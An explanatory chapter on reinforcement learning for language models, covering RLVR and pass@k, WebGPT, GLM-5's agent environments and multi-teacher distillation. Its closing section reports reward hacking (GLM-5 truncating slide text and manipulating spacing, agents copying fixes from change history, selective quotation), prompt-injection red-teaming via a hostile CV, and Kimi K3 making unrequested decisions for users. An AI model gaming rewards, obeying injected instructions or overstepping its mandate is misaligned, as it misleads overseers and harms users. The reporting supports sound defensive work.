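As with the translation systems, a policy gradient can reinforce only answers that the model produces. This raises the question of whether RLVR teaches a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

Yue and colleagues approached this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

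1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

They found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained models were better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one of these benchmarks, Minerva, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. The base models also already gave the trained models' solutions a reasonable probability. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, produced similar results, which suggests that the starting model mattered more than the choice of algorithm. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions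 extended the range of problems a model could solve.

Zhang and colleagues studied which token choices RLVR changes. Training with GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's top token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the full gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

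The base model wrote 96% of the text in these solutions, so it already had most of the necessary skill. But it would not have chosen the rest by itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening and used the base model's top choice wherever the two models differed, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Sampling that favoured the base model's more probable answers brought no consistent gain on AIME either. RLVR had therefore done more than make those answers more probable.

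Overall pass@k scores can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more of the other problems stopped being solvable, so the total did not show the gain. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. The model can still learn from such problems if a later attempt succeeds.

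A model may also solve new problems by combining skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities this way, by improving simpler steps. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will succeed about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about once in eight. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether one looks at the steps or the whole problem.

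Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found evidence of such combination in Countdown, a puzzle in which a player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, using expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult.

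Other experiments found clearer limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models improved greatly on separate maths skills but usually failed problems that combined two of them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took a model from chaining two subproblems to chaining three to five, but only if SFT had included two-part examples. Without these examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the individual skills. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach composition. A learned strategy may also fail to transfer. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), models used the intended method on familiar problems but fell back on a brittle one in unfamiliar domains.

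Most of this evidence suggests that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already sometimes solve after its earlier training. It does not show that the range of problems a model can solve is fixed. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training extended that range, and they extended it themselves by changing the agent between rounds of reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran standard GRPO on problems chosen for their difficulty. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 points with ordinary RLVR.

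## WebGPT and later agents: tasks in which the model's actions have consequences

DeepSeek changed the reward function for R1 but kept the task of basic RLHF, in which the episode ends once the model has answered. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had already changed the task by giving GPT-3 a text-only web browser, so each command the model wrote determined what it read next. By 2026, developers were training agents to repair software in episodes of up to 200 turns.

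### A text browser as the task

Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum. At each step, the model reads a summary of the browser's state, including the question and the visible part of the current page. It then writes one command, such as searching with Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser carries out the command and produces a new summary, which is the model's only memory of earlier steps. When the model stops browsing, it writes an answer based on the passages it has quoted.

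GPT-3 hadn't been trained on the format of the commands, so Nakano and colleagues first trained it by SFT on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser. They then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons between answers. The quotes made judging easier because people could check claims against the quoted sources instead of researching them. During reinforcement learning with PPO, the reward model scored only the final answer.

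After each episode, the model wrote 15 more answers from the same quotes without browsing again. This small change to the task roughly doubled the sample efficiency of training. Answering explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, and practicing it took far fewer steps.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Nakano and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the SFT model browsed and answered 64 times and the same reward model picked the best answer. People preferred these answers to the SFT model's single answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the PPO model's answers. Choosing among several answers from the PPO model was hardly better than choosing among the SFT model's, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its main system. People preferred that system's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit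 answers 69% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues suggest that the unpredictability of the web favoured repeated attempts, since the model could visit many more sites and the reward model could then evaluate what the model had found. If one browsing session has a 10% chance of finding a good source, 64 independent sessions have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. Making many attempts at the answer may also help in itself. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from SFT and best-of-n sampling, so PPO may have exploited its errors more easily. PPO also needs careful tuning. The experiments don't show how much each factor mattered.

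Best-of-64 takes a lot of computation to use, because one question can require 64 sessions of up to 100 commands each. PPO moves the extra computation into training, and it helped when the model had only one attempt.

### Why the gradient skips the web pages

Write s_t for what the model reads before step t, a_t for what it writes, and q for the probability of what the environment returns. If D(x) is the probability of drawing prompt x, an episode has the probability

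P = D(x) × Π π(a_t | s_t) × Π q(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Basic RLHF has one step and no q. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums. Neither D nor q depends on the model's weights, so their gradients are zero. With R for the reward of the whole episode, the policy gradient is

∇J = E[ R Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ],

where the sum covers only the text that the model wrote. Developers don't need a formula for Bing's results, just as they didn't need a derivative for BLEU. They only have to run the search.

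The environment still matters because it supplies the states. The same search can return different pages on different days, and a user can reply to the same message in many ways. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that results about token-level rewards don't hold here if they assume each action has only one possible outcome. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* notes that an agent observes only part of the environment's state, as when WebGPT sees one page of the web. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes the usual reward in such tasks, which is a single number between 0 and 1 given after the last turn.

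### An episode with three tool calls

Suppose a model with a search tool has to name the capital of Australia. It searches, opens a travel page about Sydney by mistake, opens an encyclopedia page about Canberra and answers "Canberra.", which earns a reward of 1. Three other attempts end in "Sydney.", "Sydney." and "Canberra?", with rewards of 0, 0 and 0.5. The average of the four rewards is 0.375, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.625. The table uses invented but plausible token counts:

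| Part of the episode | Source | Tokens | Factor on ∇ log π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | User | 7 | None |
| Search command | Model | 8 | 0.625 |
| Search results | Search engine | 400 | None |
| Command to open the travel page | Model | 6 | 0.625 |
| Travel page | Website | 1,500 | None |
| Command to open the encyclopedia page | Model | 6 | 0.625 |
| Encyclopedia page | Website | 2,000 | None |
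| "Canberra." and the end marker | Model | 3 | 0.625 |

The update directly raises the probability of only 23 tokens out of nearly 4,000. If the program included the web pages too, it would train the model to write travel pages. The pages still affect the update, because they are the context in which the model chose its next command.

Opening the travel page wasted a step, but it gets the same credit as opening the encyclopedia. In an episode where the model opened the encyclopedia and still answered "Sydney.", the useful command would get −0.375. Useful commands appear more often in successful episodes, so training over many episodes can distinguish them from wasteful ones, but a single episode gives little evidence about any one command.

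Developers can correct some of this directly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a software agent with one pass-or-fail reward at the end of each episode. The team gave the tokens of malformed tool calls a separate negative advantage. It also excluded from the loss any episodes that ran out of time or turns, because an unfinished episode doesn't show that the earlier steps were wrong.

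### Building environments for GLM-5

*GLM-5* (2026) describes how Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained an openly released model with 744 billion weights. After SFT, they used reinforcement learning to train the model first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and then on general conversation.

| Part | WebGPT with PPO | GLM-5's agent stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a question using a text browser | Repair software, do jobs in a computer terminal or search the web |
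| Agent | GPT-3 after SFT on browsing | GLM-5 after SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning |
| Reward function | A reward model fitted to human comparisons, minus a KL penalty | Software tests or a check against a known answer |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | A policy gradient with the group's average reward as the baseline |

For the software tasks, the team collected real bug reports and feature requests, and the code changes that had resolved them. An automated pipeline installed each project and found the commands that run its tests. To check whether a repair works, the team used tests that fail before the original change and pass after it, along with tests that pass both before and after to check that the repair hasn't broken anything else. This produced over 10,000 environments in nine programming languages.

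Language models wrote the terminal tasks, including the tests. Another agent then checked that the tests matched the instructions and looked for shortcuts that would pass them. For web searches, the team linked facts from more than two million pages and turned chains of these facts into questions. It dropped any question that a model without tools answered correctly in one of eight attempts, and any that an early search agent could solve in a few steps. Another agent rejected questions with wrong or multiple answers.

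The task also includes what the model gets to read. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, GLM-5 scored 55.3% with its full history. With the same weights, hiding all but the five most recent tool results raised the score to 62.0%, and clearing the whole tool history whenever the text grew too long raised it further, to 75.9%.

### Updating the model while slow episodes run

Some agent episodes take far longer than others, and GPUs would stand idle if each update waited for the slowest episode. The GLM-5 team therefore used separate GPUs for running episodes and for training. More than 1,000 episodes could run at once. The training GPUs updated the weights when enough episodes had finished, and regularly sent the new weights to the GPUs running the episodes.

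The model can therefore change in the middle of an episode, so no single old policy generated the whole text. The team recorded each token's probability when the model sampled it and used that as the denominator of the probability ratio. If the ratio fell outside a set range, the program dropped the token from the update. Suppose the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and the probability of a useful token has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3. The ratio is 0.6, so the token is dropped, whereas PPO's clip would still have pushed its probability back up. The GLM-5 team gave up that correction to keep training stable and avoid storing old versions of the model.

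The team also discarded episodes that had started under a much older version of the model. The program excluded episodes that failed because the sandbox, the isolated computer that runs the agent's commands, had crashed, since a reward of 0 would have penalised the model for a fault it hadn't caused. If more than half of a group remained, the program repeated valid episodes to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it dropped the group.

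Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, needed even more of this infrastructure. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on agent tasks of up to a million tokens, using a system that saves the state of unfinished episodes and their sandboxes. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, training and evaluation used 51.2 million sandboxes.

### Where human preferences remain

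GLM-5's general stage combined fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that judge responses. The team considers rules precise but narrow. It found that the reward models give steadier rewards than the language-model judges but are easier to exploit. The team also used responses written by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written responses tends to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

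NVIDIA still used RLHF to train a chat specialist for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights. As the policy models it trained grew larger, they exploited the reward model more, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. NVIDIA therefore built a judge from Ultra to supply the reward. The judge can follow written principles, so the team could target a weakness in the chat model by changing those principles, without retraining the judge.

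### Specialists merged into one model

Training one model on many kinds of task at once leaves few examples of each in a batch, and training on them in sequence can weaken earlier skills. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each area, mostly by reinforcement learning, and combine the specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities.

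Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, start the student and all the specialists from the same SFT model. The student responds to a prompt, and the specialist for that area computes the probability it would have given each token. The advantage of token y_t is

A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | s_t) − log π(y_t | s_t).

Suppose the student gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each as the first token, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The advantage is log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 if the student samples "Canberra" and log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 if it samples "Sydney". Every token gets its own signal, without waiting for the end of the episode.

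MOPD changes the reward function. Its formula for A_t is the KL penalty of RLHF with β = 1 and the teacher as the reference model, and there is no other reward. The prompts can stay the same, and the learning algorithm is still a policy gradient. Tests and human preferences now affect the student only through the specialists trained on them.

Ma and colleagues compared ways of combining three specialists, in maths, instruction following and software repair, using a 30-billion-weight model. The table gives the share of the specialists' improvement that each method achieved, averaged over the three areas:

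| Method | Share of improvement |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all areas together | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one area after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

MOPD leveled off after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per area in instruction following and software repair, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 for reinforcement learning on all areas together. But MOPD can begin only after someone has trained the specialists.

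NVIDIA trained more than ten specialists and merged them into a student model in two rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the student rose from 65.8% to 71.7%, close to the specialist's 72.5%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it rose only from 25.6% to 26.7%, although the specialist scored 32.1%. According to NVIDIA, this gain was small because the teacher can score only what the student generates, so it can't pass on reasoning that rarely appears in the student's output. A little SFT on the teachers' data beforehand helped with agent tasks. On GDPval, a test of office work, the student scored 46.7 with it and 35.3 without it.

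The mix of tasks must also be chosen carefully. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that a task area's influence on training depends on its number of tokens, not its number of prompts. If software episodes average 20,000 tokens and chats average 500, a mix with equal numbers of each gives chat only 2.4% of the training signal.

The number of specialists varies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two, one for agent tasks and one for alignment, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve. Kimi K3 had nine, according to Lambert. The GLM-5 team used distillation differently, with models from earlier training stages as teachers, to restore skills that later stages had weakened.

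### Flaws that agents learn to use

An agent can influence the evidence that determines its reward. WebGPT chose the quotes that labelers would see, and Nakano and colleagues warn that this encourages selective quotation. They also point out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source for its answer, and reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this if the model tried it. WebGPT couldn't edit pages because its browser only allowed it to search and follow existing links.

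Such exploitation occurred when GLM-5 was trained to make presentation slides. One part of the reward measured the layout of the finished slides. The model learned to satisfy these measurements without improving the slides, by cutting off text that didn't fit and manipulating the spacing. The team fixed the rendering program so that these tricks no longer worked. Over the whole of the slide training, the share of slides with the right proportions rose from 40% to 92%. In 67.5% of comparisons, human judges preferred GLM-5's slides to those of the older GLM-4.5. This is better evidence of quality, because the judges weren't applying the reward's layout rules.

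In software tasks, a project's files often include a history of changes, which may contain the repair that the agent has to write. An agent that copied this repair would pass every hidden test. To prevent this, NVIDIA deleted all later changes from the history and blocked commands that could download them again.

Text from the environment can also contain hostile instructions. For example, a CV that an agent has to summarise might include an instruction to alter a database. NVIDIA had one model rewrite such instructions until another model followed them, then trained a specialist safety model on the successful attacks. A program checked whether the safety model had made the tool call that the attack was meant to trigger.

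An agent can learn unwanted behaviour even when the test used to reward it isn't faulty. Kimi (2026) lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. When a request is ambiguous or a minor problem comes up, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Kimi attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. If such tasks reward only finished work, an agent gets no reward for stopping to ask. Kimi advises developers who need firm limits to write them into K3's instructions.
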